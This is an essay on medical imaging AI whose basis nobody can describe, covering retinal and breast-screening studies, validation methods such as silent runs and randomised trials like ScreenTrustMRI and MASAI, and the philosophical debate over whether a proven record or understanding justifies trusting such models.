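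These discoveries are about judges and don't show which defendants are dangerous. They also don't prove that the face itself sways the judge, because a well-groomed defendant may have a better lawyer too. But the claims are now clear enough that a researcher could test them by showing judges the same case file with different photographs.

Members of the public could name the features because everyone has a lifetime of practice describing faces, but even specialists may lack the words to describe the features of a retina.

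Still, specialists can sometimes describe the patterns a network finds. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 46,496 cross-sectional retinal scans without giving it any diagnoses, and sorted scans into 30 groups by similarity. The patients had age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Two teams of specialists independently described what ten scans from each group had in common, then checked each description on ten more. Their descriptions matched for 27 groups. Sixteen of these showed subtypes or combinations of signs that current grading systems do not use, and some were new to the specialists.

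The study also indicates roughly how much accuracy people lose by insisting on groups they can describe. For predicting how many letters a patient could read on an eye chart, the average error was 18.4 letters with the standard grading system, 11.5 with the groups and 10.0 with an opaque model. The groups kept about four-fifths of the opaque model's advantage over the standard system. For predicting when the disease would reach its late stage, the errors were 0.76, 0.75 and 0.71 years in the same order, so the groups kept only about a fifth. These figures slightly overstate how well the descriptions alone would predict, because the network calculated how well each scan fitted each group, and the prediction included the three groups that nobody could describe.

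### When there may be no short description

In their 2020 study, Yamashita and colleagues suggest that nobody had noticed the difference between men's and women's retinas because no single factor stands out and the difference appears only when many are combined. If a prediction rests on 177 weak cues, a full description of it must list every cue and its weight. Researchers could test each one, but they would have no short rule to teach.

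The search methods would tend to miss the cues on such a list. Moving one of those cues by a standard deviation multiplies the odds of "male" by about 1.22, which raises a score of 0.50 only to 0.55. StylEx keeps an attribute only if it often moves the score by more than 0.15, so it would discard all 177 unless its generator combined several into one attribute. Similarly, *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (2026), a review by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, reports that methods that flag anything unusual in a scan are biased towards signs with strong contrast and clear outlines.

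A search may also fail because people gave up too soon. Delavari and colleagues give the example of sexing day-old chicks, which seemed to require years of experience until researchers identified one simple feature. Novices who had the feature explained to them quickly matched the professionals.

The retina might also contain a simple sex difference that people have overlooked. In the study of 112 volunteers, the amount of blue on the temple side of the optic disc differed between men and women by almost one standard deviation. If the values follow bell curves, that measurement alone would give an AUC of about 0.75 on those eyes, nearly as high as the 0.78 for the whole formula. This undermines the claim that nothing stands out, although the volunteers were young and mostly short-sighted, and the best of 39 measurements is likely to look better than it is. The Vancouver team converted its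 photographs to shades of grey before measuring brightness, so it could have missed much of a difference in colour.

Researchers could test in several ways whether a long list of cues explains a network's performance or whether important cues are still missing. For example, they could choose men and women whose retinas match on every named measurement and run one of the large networks on them. A fall in its AUC from 0.97 to 0.60 would suggest that the named measurements account for most of what the network uses, while a fall to only 0.95 would suggest that they account for very little.

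Researchers could also rank a network's attributes by how strongly each affects the score, including those with small effects, and count how many are needed to recover most of the network's accuracy. If ten are enough, somebody should be able to describe them. If accuracy rises gradually over hundreds of attributes, and independent teams using different methods find the same thing, a short description probably doesn't exist. Neither result would be conclusive, because one well-chosen concept can sometimes replace a hundred measurements, as "longer eye" might do here.

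In a third test, volunteers could practise on thousands of pairs of retinas, seeing the right answer after each one but no description of what to look for. If they reached 85 per cent, the pattern would be visible even though nobody could yet name it. Lang and colleagues found something similar with StylEx, when experts could see an image change but could not describe how. If the volunteers stayed near 66 per cent, the rest of the pattern would probably be too faint or too scattered for people to see, and they would need software to measure it.

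## How can a prediction be checked when nobody can see its basis?

People can check whether a model's predictions come true even if nobody can describe the pattern behind them. The checks range from a test on spare images, which may take an afternoon, to a randomised trial, which takes years. Failing one is a good reason not to trust the model, though passing them may not be enough to justify trust. Passing a stronger check doesn't guarantee passing a weaker one, so a model can do well in a trial and still fail at the next hospital.

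### Tests on images that already exist

The easiest check is to test the model on held-out data, images that the builders kept out of training. This rules out memorisation, provided that all of one patient's images are on the same side of the split and the builders use the test set only once. If a team tries 20 worthless versions of a model on the same 50 cancer scans and 50 healthy ones, the best will have an AUC of about 0.61 by luck, assuming the versions make unrelated errors. Even a properly run held-out test doesn't expose shortcuts.

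If a model passes external validation, its accuracy there can't depend on clues found only at the training hospitals, such as the style of lettering on their X-rays. It could still depend on something hospitals have in common, such as the tubes they put in collapsed lungs. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on a shortcut, the new scanner may have blurred a real sign, or the new hospital may define the disease differently. A researcher who wants to know whether the pattern is real needs to know which explanation is right, though a hospital deciding whether to buy the model doesn't.

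Testing within one site or scanner needs no new data. The developers compare sick and healthy patients from the same hospital, and if possible from the same machine and ward, so that recognising the hospital no longer helps the model. But every division leaves fewer patients per group. If 450 cases come from two hospitals with three machines each, and the team also divides them by the four seasons, the average group has fewer than 19 cases. Patients within a group may also differ in ways nobody has thought of.

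As a negative control, researchers can also train the same kind of network on the same images to predict something the images should not reveal, as in the study of knee X-rays and beer. That network's AUC of 0.73 gives a rough idea of how well a network can predict from shortcuts alone in that collection. If another network predicted a new disease from the same X-rays with an AUC of 0.74, the result would be little evidence that it had detected signs of the disease.

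A low score on the control is less informative. Suppose a hospital sends patients with suspected cancer to its newest scanner. Liking beans has nothing to do with which scanner a patient gets, so a network trained to predict a taste for beans might do no better than guessing, while the cancer network could still be relying on differences between scanners. Another check is to train a network on a part of the image that shouldn't show the disease, such as the empty border around the body. If that network can predict cancer, the image collection contains a shortcut, though the main model may not use it.

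### Running the model in silence

In a silent run, a hospital applies the model to every new patient but hides the scores from the doctors, then compares them with what happens to the patients. The researchers have to settle on the model and the cut-off before the run starts, so they can't adjust either to suit the results. The run includes the blurred scans and unusual patients that a research collection may leave out. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the outcomes.

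It also shows how many people the hospital would have to call back. REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's model for early pancreatic cancer, had a sensitivity of 73 per cent and a specificity of about 81 or 88 per cent, depending on the test. If those rates held for 10,000 new scans, the results would be as follows:

| People with cancer | Specificity | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
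|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 88% | 73 | 1,188 | 5.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 81% | 73 | 1,881 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 7 | 1,199 | 0.6% |

One in 100 is a high rate for pancreatic cancer, so the first two rows would apply only to a group at unusual risk.

Good results are also easy to overinterpret when a disease is rare. In December 2026, a Cambridge team reported that its AI, also called RADAR but unrelated to Alibaba's model, had found all 13 kidney cancers in a test. The measured sensitivity was 100 per cent, but a model that misses some cancers will often find 13 in a row. If *s* is the true sensitivity, the chance of finding all 13 is *s*¹³.

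| True sensitivity | Chance of finding 13 out of 13 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 80% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 2.4% |

The test is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 75 per cent. This follows the usual statistical standard, which rejects a value only if it would give such a good result less than 2.5 per cent of the time. The model would have to find 72 cancers without missing any to rule out a sensitivity below 95 per cent.

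The main weakness of a silent run is that nobody investigates the cases the model flags. If the model detects a real tumour that causes no symptoms for years, the record will show a false alarm. Researchers need another way to check whether flagged patients have tumours.

### A second instrument

Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm has tested an AI called AISmartDensity in this way, in a trial called ScreenTrustMRI. Women in Sweden have a screening mammogram every two years, and at Karolinska two radiologists read each one. AISmartDensity also scored the mammograms. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the AI rated 4,555 of 59,810 women as high-risk although the radiologists had passed their mammograms as normal.

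*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that averages the scores of three kinds of network and adjusts for age. One kind predicts whether a woman without cancer will be diagnosed with it within five years, another estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for signs of an existing tumour. A high score therefore means roughly that a normal result is less reliable than it looks, which a radiologist couldn't confirm by pointing to a spot.

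About a third of the women invited, 1,315, agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to an extra MRI scan and the other 652 to normal screening only. MRI uses magnetic fields and an injected dye that tends to collect in tumours, rather than X-rays, so a metal marker or an odd setting on the mammogram can't produce a lump on the MRI scan.

559 women had the scan. Radiologists saw something that needed checking in 95 of them, doctors took biopsies from 71, and 36 had cancer. The radiologists weren't blinded, which may have made them quicker to call for a biopsy. But they had to find something to biopsy, and the diagnosis came from examining the tissue.

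So about 6 per cent of the women who had the scan had cancer, close to the share of correct flags in the first row of the REDMOD table. A flag that is wrong 94 per cent of the time can still be useful if the next test is accurate and does little harm. Finding such a test is harder for REDMOD, because a cancer that is too early to see on CT may also be too early to see on other scanners.

The MRI scans also found more cancers than old records had suggested. In an earlier study of stored mammograms, the examinations the AI selected included up to 29 cancers per 1,000, compared with 64 per 1,000 MRI scans in the trial. The trial's volunteers may have had a higher risk of cancer than other women, but part of the difference probably comes from tumours that would have been counted as false alarms in the old records.

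The main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted "early detection failures", defined as a cancer found between screenings (an interval cancer), an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 failures per 1,000 women without the extra MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

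These rates correspond to about 3 women in the MRI group and 17 in the other. If MRI had made no difference, the chance of 3 or fewer of the 20 failures being in the MRI group would have been less than 1 in 800. The size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence. With so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 100 per cent.

The better test of the AI is to compare women with high and low scores who had only normal screening, because comparing MRI with no MRI mainly tests the extra scan. Gudmundsson puts the rate of failures among the low scorers at just under 3 per 1,000, about a ninth of the rate among high scorers without MRI. All the mammograms came from one hospital and one make of machine, so the model can't have separated the two groups by recognising either. The low scorers were not volunteers, but it's hard to believe that volunteering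 alone explains a ninefold difference.

Radiologists may have been able to see some of this themselves. Salim and colleagues say that some of the mammograms showed faint suspicious signs in hindsight, and they planned to have radiologists read the images again. If the radiologists find many of the cancers the second time, the AI did better partly because it detected visible signs that people had overlooked.

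### What ScreenTrustMRI leaves open

The trial doesn't show that the AI's score is the best way to choose women for MRI, because every woman in it had a high score. Extra imaging finds extra cancers however the women are chosen. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a Japanese trial that gave women in their forties ultrasound as well as mammography, without selecting them by risk. Sensitivity was 91 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for mammography alone. In one earlier study that Salim and colleagues cite, extra MRI found 22.6 cancers per 1,000 among women at average risk.

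The AI's 64 per 1,000 is well above that, and above the 16.5 per 1,000 in DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, which are harder to read on a mammogram. According to Hall, extra MRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial and 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. That is one fewer interval cancer for about every 50 women selected by the AI, compared with one for about every 240 selected by density. The gap is large enough to be persuasive, though the trials took place in different countries with women of different ages. A direct test would randomly assign women to one method of selection or the other.

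The way the researchers counted failures may have made MRI look better than it was. About a quarter of the tumours found by MRI, or about nine, were 17 millimetres or larger. At most five of those were non-invasive, so if the rest had counted as failures, the MRI group should have had more than three failures. The count seems to have left out cancers found by the extra scan itself, although an equally large tumour found at a control woman's next mammogram did count. However, most of the difference between the groups was in interval cancers, for which tumour size is irrelevant.

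Women in the control group also knew they had joined a study for people with high scores and had not received a scan. Some may have gone to a doctor sooner with a lump, or paid for their own scan. Any cancer found that way would have counted as an interval cancer, which could have widened the gap a little.

Nobody knows yet whether the extra scans save lives. The MRI scans found 36 cancers but seem to have prevented only about 14 failures. The other 22 or so might have been found at the next mammogram while still small, or not for years. Some might never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. CMA's summary of the DENSE trial raises the same concern about slow-growing tumours. The two groups had only about 20 failures together, so there would be too few deaths to compare, even with much longer follow-up.

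The benefit would probably shrink if women had an MRI scan at every screening. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* reports that the detection rate in DENSE fell from 16.5 per 1,000 in the first round to 5.8 in the second, because the first round had already found most of the tumours that had built up.

ScreenTrustMRI was not an external validation either. Most of the training images for the hospital's own networks came from Karolinska, where the trial took place. Using one hospital and one make of machine made a shortcut less likely, but it is unclear how well the AI would work elsewhere. The researchers say the AI still needs testing on other equipment, and it has no approval for clinical use.

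### A trial of AI and radiologists together

MASAI, a much larger Swedish trial, tested whether AI helps radiologists read mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

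| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but it's easy to misread. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding more cancers raises it even if no interval cancer is prevented. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4 per cent, so the extra cancers found at screening would by themselves have produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

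Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups of nearly equal size, most of the additional cancers, apart from some due to chance, must be ones that would have surfaced after more than two years or never. Finding the later-surfacing cancers early may well be valuable, and longer follow-up should help to distinguish them from those that would never have surfaced.

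Interval cancers were the trial's main measure, and the 12 per cent reduction was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by treating the reduction as established.

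A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a real reduction of this size. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Even that might be too few, although women in England wait three years between screenings, so more interval cancers will occur and a reduction will be easier to detect.

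MASAI is good evidence that radiologists with this AI do at least as well as two radiologists without it, and an interim analysis found that using the AI cut reading work by 44 per cent. It is weaker evidence about detections that no one can explain, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. A sign that only the AI could detect would have helped only if the radiologist saw something at the marked place or trusted the AI without seeing anything. ScreenTrustMRI avoided this problem by sending women straight to MRI.

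### Monitoring in use

A trial tests one version of a model at particular hospitals in particular years. The MASAI trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine at four Swedish sites. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that hospitals should introduce AI only with continuous monitoring, because its effects may differ between screening programmes and change over time.

A fault is slow to show up in the outcomes that matter most. At MASAI's rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women in a year could expect 15 or 16 interval cancers among them in the following two years. If a scanner update made the AI worse and the number rose by half, the clinic would see about 23. Chance alone would produce that many about one time in 20, so even after three years the clinic couldn't be sure that anything was wrong.

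A clinic can catch some faults much sooner by tracking the share of patients the model flags. If an AI normally flags 7.6 per cent of mammograms, as the Stockholm one did, a clinic that takes 200 a week should see about 15 flags. Thirty in one week would almost certainly mean that something had changed. The staff wouldn't know whether the cause was a new scanner setting, a different group of patients or a software fault, but they could stop relying on the scores until they found out.

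The number of flags can stay steady even if the model is flagging the wrong 15 women. Clinics can check for this by running the model on a fixed set of old scans with known outcomes after every software update. Old scans won't reveal a problem with a new scanner, but the clinic could scan some volunteers on the old and new machines and compare the scores, or track how many flags lead to a confirmed diagnosis.

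### When the outcome cannot settle it

All these checks depend on finding out what was true of the patient, and sometimes that takes too long. ScreenTrustMRI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result more than five years later, even though it needed only 27 months of follow-up for each woman. If a model uses a chest X-ray to predict whether someone will die within twelve years, a new trial would take over a decade, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

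Researchers can use twelve-year-old X-rays instead, but hospitals may since have replaced the machines that took them and changed how they treat patients. They can also measure something that happens sooner, such as the size of a tumour at diagnosis. This assumes that improving the early measure also improves the later one, which may not be true. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026), MRI screening found more early cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones.

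Other predictions have no outcome to check against, because the label is only an opinion. One of the networks in AISmartDensity learned from radiologists' ratings of how difficult normal mammograms were to read. No biopsy can show that a rating of "difficult" is correct. The researchers avoided the problem by making the rating part of a score they could test. For 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI found, the score for hidden tumours or future risk was higher than the score for visible signs of cancer. This suggests that the opinions contained something useful, although it doesn't show how much came from the network trained on them and how much from the one that predicted risk.

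Some predictions can't be checked against an independent measurement or outcome. If a model rates how severe a rash looks, researchers can measure only how well its ratings agree with those of dermatologists. They can still test its consistency by having it rate two photographs of the same rash taken within ten minutes. If the ratings are very different, at least one is wrong. Identical ratings are much weaker evidence that the model is accurate, since a model that called every rash "moderate" would also produce them.

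Perhaps the hardest prediction to check is one that leads doctors to prevent the event. Suppose a model identifies 1,000 people as high-risk, and 100 of them would have a heart attack within five years if untreated, compared with 20 in every 1,000 of the others. Doctors treat the whole high-risk group and prevent 80 of the 100 heart attacks. Both groups then have 20 heart attacks per 1,000 people, so anyone who looked only at the outcomes would conclude that the model couldn't distinguish high-risk people from the rest.

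Something very similar would have happened in Stockholm without a control group. If every woman with a high score had received an MRI scan, the failure rate would have been about 5 per 1,000 among high scorers and 3 per 1,000 among low scorers, and the score would have looked almost useless. But the rate was 26 per 1,000 among high scorers who did not have an MRI, which shows that the score was useful. Even without a control group, the biopsies would have preserved some of the evidence, because doctors can examine a tumour they have found early, whereas they have nothing to examine when a heart attack never happens.

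Hospitals can preserve the evidence by completing a silent run before anyone acts on the scores. Once doctors start acting on the scores, they could leave a random share of high scorers untreated, but this becomes harder to justify as the evidence for treatment grows. Comparing treated patients with those who refused treatment is easier but less reliable, because people who refuse may differ in other ways that affect their health. If the scanners change five years later, the old silent run may no longer apply, and a new one would require hiding warnings that doctors have come to depend on.

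## Is a proven record enough, or does trust require understanding?

Suppose a model has passed every check a hospital can run, including a randomised trial, and it flags a scan that looks normal. Some philosophers and doctors think its record alone justifies relying on the flag. Others want somebody to understand what the flag is based on first, but they disagree about whether that means understanding the model, the disease or the individual patient's result.

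### The case for a proven record

The philosopher Alex John London made one of the best-known cases for relying on the record in 2019. His argument has three premises.

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and after half a century of use nobody is certain how lithium steadies a patient's mood.
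2. Theories about why a treatment works are often less reliable than trials of whether it works. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because theory suggested that this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected high doses of two vitamin supplements to protect people at risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those who took them got more cancer.
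3. Choosing a less accurate model harms patients, because it misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests they don't need.

London concludes that where medicine knows little about causes, tested accuracy should count for more than an explanation. But he would restrict each system to the exact task researchers have tested it on, use data from varied places, compare it with standard care in trials and keep auditing it afterwards.

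The failed theories are good evidence that a plausible explanation cannot replace a trial. But an explanation may still be necessary even with a trial, because the two may guard against different mistakes.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain how a record could justify a belief. On their view, computational reliabilism, doctors may believe an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons with known answers, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, a history of successes and failures, and experts' judgement. They consider experts' judgement especially important in medicine, but it helps least when no expert can see the pattern.

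Their formal definition compares a reliable process with an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. The reliable one is more likely to give trustworthy results next time, which is hard to dispute. In medical imaging, a bigger danger than luck is a model that recognises the hospital instead of the disease. Its good results have a systematic cause, so they will continue until conditions change.

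Durán and Jongsma also object to using a second program to explain the first, because the doctor would need grounds for trusting the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to many explanation tools, though not to a model simple enough for people to read directly. They accept that transparency can contribute to reliability, and at one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

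*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar practical conclusion from the failures of existing explanation methods. It argues that these failures can mislead doctors making decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. It also cautions against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Heatmaps that barely change when researchers scramble the network support the claim that explanations can mislead. But the argument concerns current methods, so better ones could weaken it.

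### The case for understanding

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations added afterwards, but she concludes that developers should build models people can understand from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself.

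Her main premise is that this need not reduce accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct. In criminal justice, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors.

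Those examples use facts that already have names, such as a person's age. For images, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head to one stored example and the throat to another, then add up the weighted similarities. These comparisons are the calculation, so they can't misrepresent it. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from.

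She also gives a general reason to expect understandable models to exist. Many different models can usually perform about equally well on a limited set of data. The larger and more varied this group of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand.

A pattern that no expert can see is the hardest case for this argument. A network of Rudin's kind could accurately report that part of a patient's pancreas resembles part of another patient's, and that the other patient later developed cancer. The radiologist would see two normal-looking pieces of pancreas and know that the network had matched them, but not what they had in common.

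Rudin replies that if an opaque model can use a hidden pattern, an interpretable one might find it too. The evidence from retinal scans is mixed. Groups of scans that specialists described in words kept most of an opaque model's advantage for one prediction, but little of it for another. So a hospital may sometimes have to choose between accuracy and understanding.

Another argument for understanding is that doctors need to know which facts a model has already used before they can combine its estimate with their own knowledge. Suppose a model reports a 5 per cent risk of cancer for a 75-year-old, and the doctor knows that people of that age have twice the average risk. If the estimate doesn't account for age, she should raise it. If the model has already detected the patient's age from the scan, as networks can from retinal images, she would be counting age twice. Rudin illustrates the general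 problem with court decisions, where a judge has to combine a risk score with facts it leaves out. Researchers can solve the age problem without knowing how the model works, by checking whether its estimates are correct within each age group, but they can't do this for every fact a doctor might know about a patient.

Rudin proposes a narrower rule than her title suggests. It would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are. London's third premise gives no reason to oppose either rule, because patients would lose no accuracy. He and Rudin disagree in practice only if the opaque model performs better, or if nobody has tried hard enough to build an interpretable one.

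### Understanding the disease or the model?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She thinks the focus on the inside of the model is mostly a mistake. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

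| What the network predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Future illnesses, from medical records | Partial, because some predictions may reflect doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Weak, because grooming and the way people pose may explain the result |

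The face network had an AUC of 0.91 for men when given five photographs of each person. Its makers treated this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. The score alone can't support that theory, because the network also used features such as grooming, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

By Sullivan's standard, the Mayo Clinic's pancreas model REDMOD still has a weak link to the disease because nobody has established what produces the textures it measures. Studying the tissue would reduce this uncertainty more than studying the model.

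Sullivan asks whether people can understand something through a model, not whether a doctor may act on its output. A prediction can be right even when the link between the model and the phenomenon is weak. But her account helps explain why a high score is less reassuring for an unfamiliar sign than for a familiar one. Before anyone trained a network on moles, decades of research had made it likely that their appearance was connected to cancer.

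Two recent replies question whether evidence for the link is enough. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, point to AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. About 170,000 known structures were available to train it, but its predictions do not explain why a protein folds as it does. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, criticises Sullivan's account and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without representing what produces it.

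### What the patient can ask for

Patients may have a claim to reasons even if those reasons would not make the prediction more accurate. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, assume for the sake of argument that AI will become more accurate, more reliable and better informed than doctors. A doctor would then be obliged to follow it, much as a general practitioner defers to a specialist. But she is also supposed to share information with the patient and reach a decision with him, which is difficult if she doesn't understand the AI's prediction.

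Durán and Jongsma reply that the patient needs an explanation of his options, not of the algorithm. A system that offers only one treatment threatens his freedom to choose, even if it is fully transparent. A better system would list several treatments, and the doctor would discuss their risks and benefits with him.

A woman flagged by the AI in the Stockholm breast-screening trial could be told that about 6 in 100 women with such a flag had cancer, and what an MRI scan involves. She could then make an informed choice, but she could not contest the flag. If a radiologist points to a white patch on her mammogram, she can reply that she had surgery there last year. But if the AI flagged her because of a pattern nobody can name, she doesn't know which facts about herself would count against the flag.

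Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, propose "institutional explanations" as a middle way between the two positions. These cover the design of the system and the reasons to trust the people who built it. A hospital can provide them even when nobody can name the pattern the model relies on. A patient might learn, for example, that the developers never tested the model on people who had had breast surgery. She would then have grounds to question her result, but she still wouldn't know whether her own surgery had affected it.

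### Is an unexplained drug a fair comparison?

Boge and Mosig describe a counterexample to London's first premise from the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a trial that lemons were an effective remedy. The British navy introduced a daily ration for all sailors in 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why until the discovery of vitamin C. The juice was less effective when it had been boiled, stored in copper, or made from West Indian limes instead of Mediterranean lemons.

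The sailors had a remedy with a proven record, but nobody knew which changes would ruin it. Modern drugs largely avoid this problem because manufacturers keep their composition fixed. A developer can keep a model's weights fixed too, but can't control the images it will receive. A new scanner or a change in its software may remove whatever the model relies on in a scan, as boiling removed what made lemon juice work.

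Drugs are also used under new conditions, as London acknowledges. Patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, and doctors have to judge whether the results still apply. But a software update can suddenly alter every scan a hospital produces, whereas human bodies don't all change at once. The comparison with a drug is therefore fairest when the model, the hospital's equipment and its settings all stay the same.

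The navy could have tested boiled juice before sending it to sea, even without knowing about vitamin C, just as a hospital can test a model on a new scanner. But somebody first has to suspect that the change matters. If a hospital makes 20 changes in a year and each takes 500 scans to test properly, testing them all would take 10,000 scans. Knowing that the model depends on fine texture might reduce the list to the two or three changes that affect texture.

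Doctors also get different feedback on drugs than on image-analysis models. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows the patient's diagnosis, can look up who took part in the trials, and can see whether the patient's mood improves. If a model wrongly clears a scan, the patient may show no sign of the mistake for years.

A diagnostic instrument is a closer comparison to image-analysis AI than a drug is. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work, and people still hold those doctors responsible for the results. But physicists and engineers do understand the scanner, and the doctor can see the tumour in the image. When an AI relies on a pattern nobody can identify, no specialist can explain its result, and the doctor can't see the pattern in the image.

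### Which patients does the record describe?

A success rate applies to a particular task and a particular group of patients. Using an accurate model for a different task can be dangerous. In a well-known case, a network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them alive.

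The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change the weight it gave to asthma. London thinks they drew the wrong lesson. He argues that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual treatment, and that the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question. He is right about that, but the readable model made the danger easy to notice. An image network could contain the same kind of pattern with nothing labelled "asthma" to alert anyone.

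Even when a model has been tested on the right task, it can be hard to say which success rate applies to a particular patient. Suppose a model was correct for 94 per cent of 2,000 test patients. The next patient is 45, has diabetes and was scanned on a new machine. The model might have been right for 90 per cent of people under 50, 96 per cent of people with diabetes and 85 per cent of those scanned on that machine. Each rate is accurate for its group, and the patient belongs to all three groups.

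Researchers could look only at the test patients who share all three characteristics, but there may be just 20 of them. If the model was right about 17, or 85 per cent, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent. Adding more characteristics makes the groups even smaller. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 groups, with an average of about two test patients in each.

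A process may be reliable under one description and unreliable under another, which is a difficulty for computational reliabilism. The skin-cancer network that Sullivan discusses is an example. Its makers trained it mainly on images of white skin, so its overall record is little evidence of how it would do on darker skin. Durán and Jongsma accept that a system's reliability can vary from one institution to another.

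Knowing what a model uses would help a doctor choose the right group. If it relies on skin colour around the mole, she should look for results from patients whose skin is similar to her patient's, and their blood pressure probably doesn't matter. Without that knowledge, researchers can still test the model in every group they can think of, and a few large differences would show up. They can't test groups that nobody has recorded, such as patients whose scans went through an older version of the scanner's software.

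### Are doctors just as opaque?

London argues that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. Doctors adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses using associations they may be unable to describe, and equally qualified doctors may disagree about the same patient. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than people.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend explanations by comparing AI models with human experts in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. Experts' accounts of their decisions often don't match how they reached them, but people still find these accounts useful. An approximate account of a model could be useful in the same way. The paper reports an experiment in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also received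 heatmaps. The radiologists became more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

That result challenges the view that such explanations are useless. But the heatmaps work partly by directing radiologists' attention to lesions they can see, so they would help much less with patterns they can't see. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse, and they don't consider explanations a complete solution. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends explanations against doubts about their reliability.

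A doctor's reasons can be useful even if they are not what led her to the diagnosis. If she says that a lung lesion has an irregular edge, a colleague can look at the edge and weigh it as evidence. She can also change her mind if she learns that the patient had surgery there, or admit that she has never seen a case like it. A plain image classifier produces only a score and can't use information that isn't in the image.

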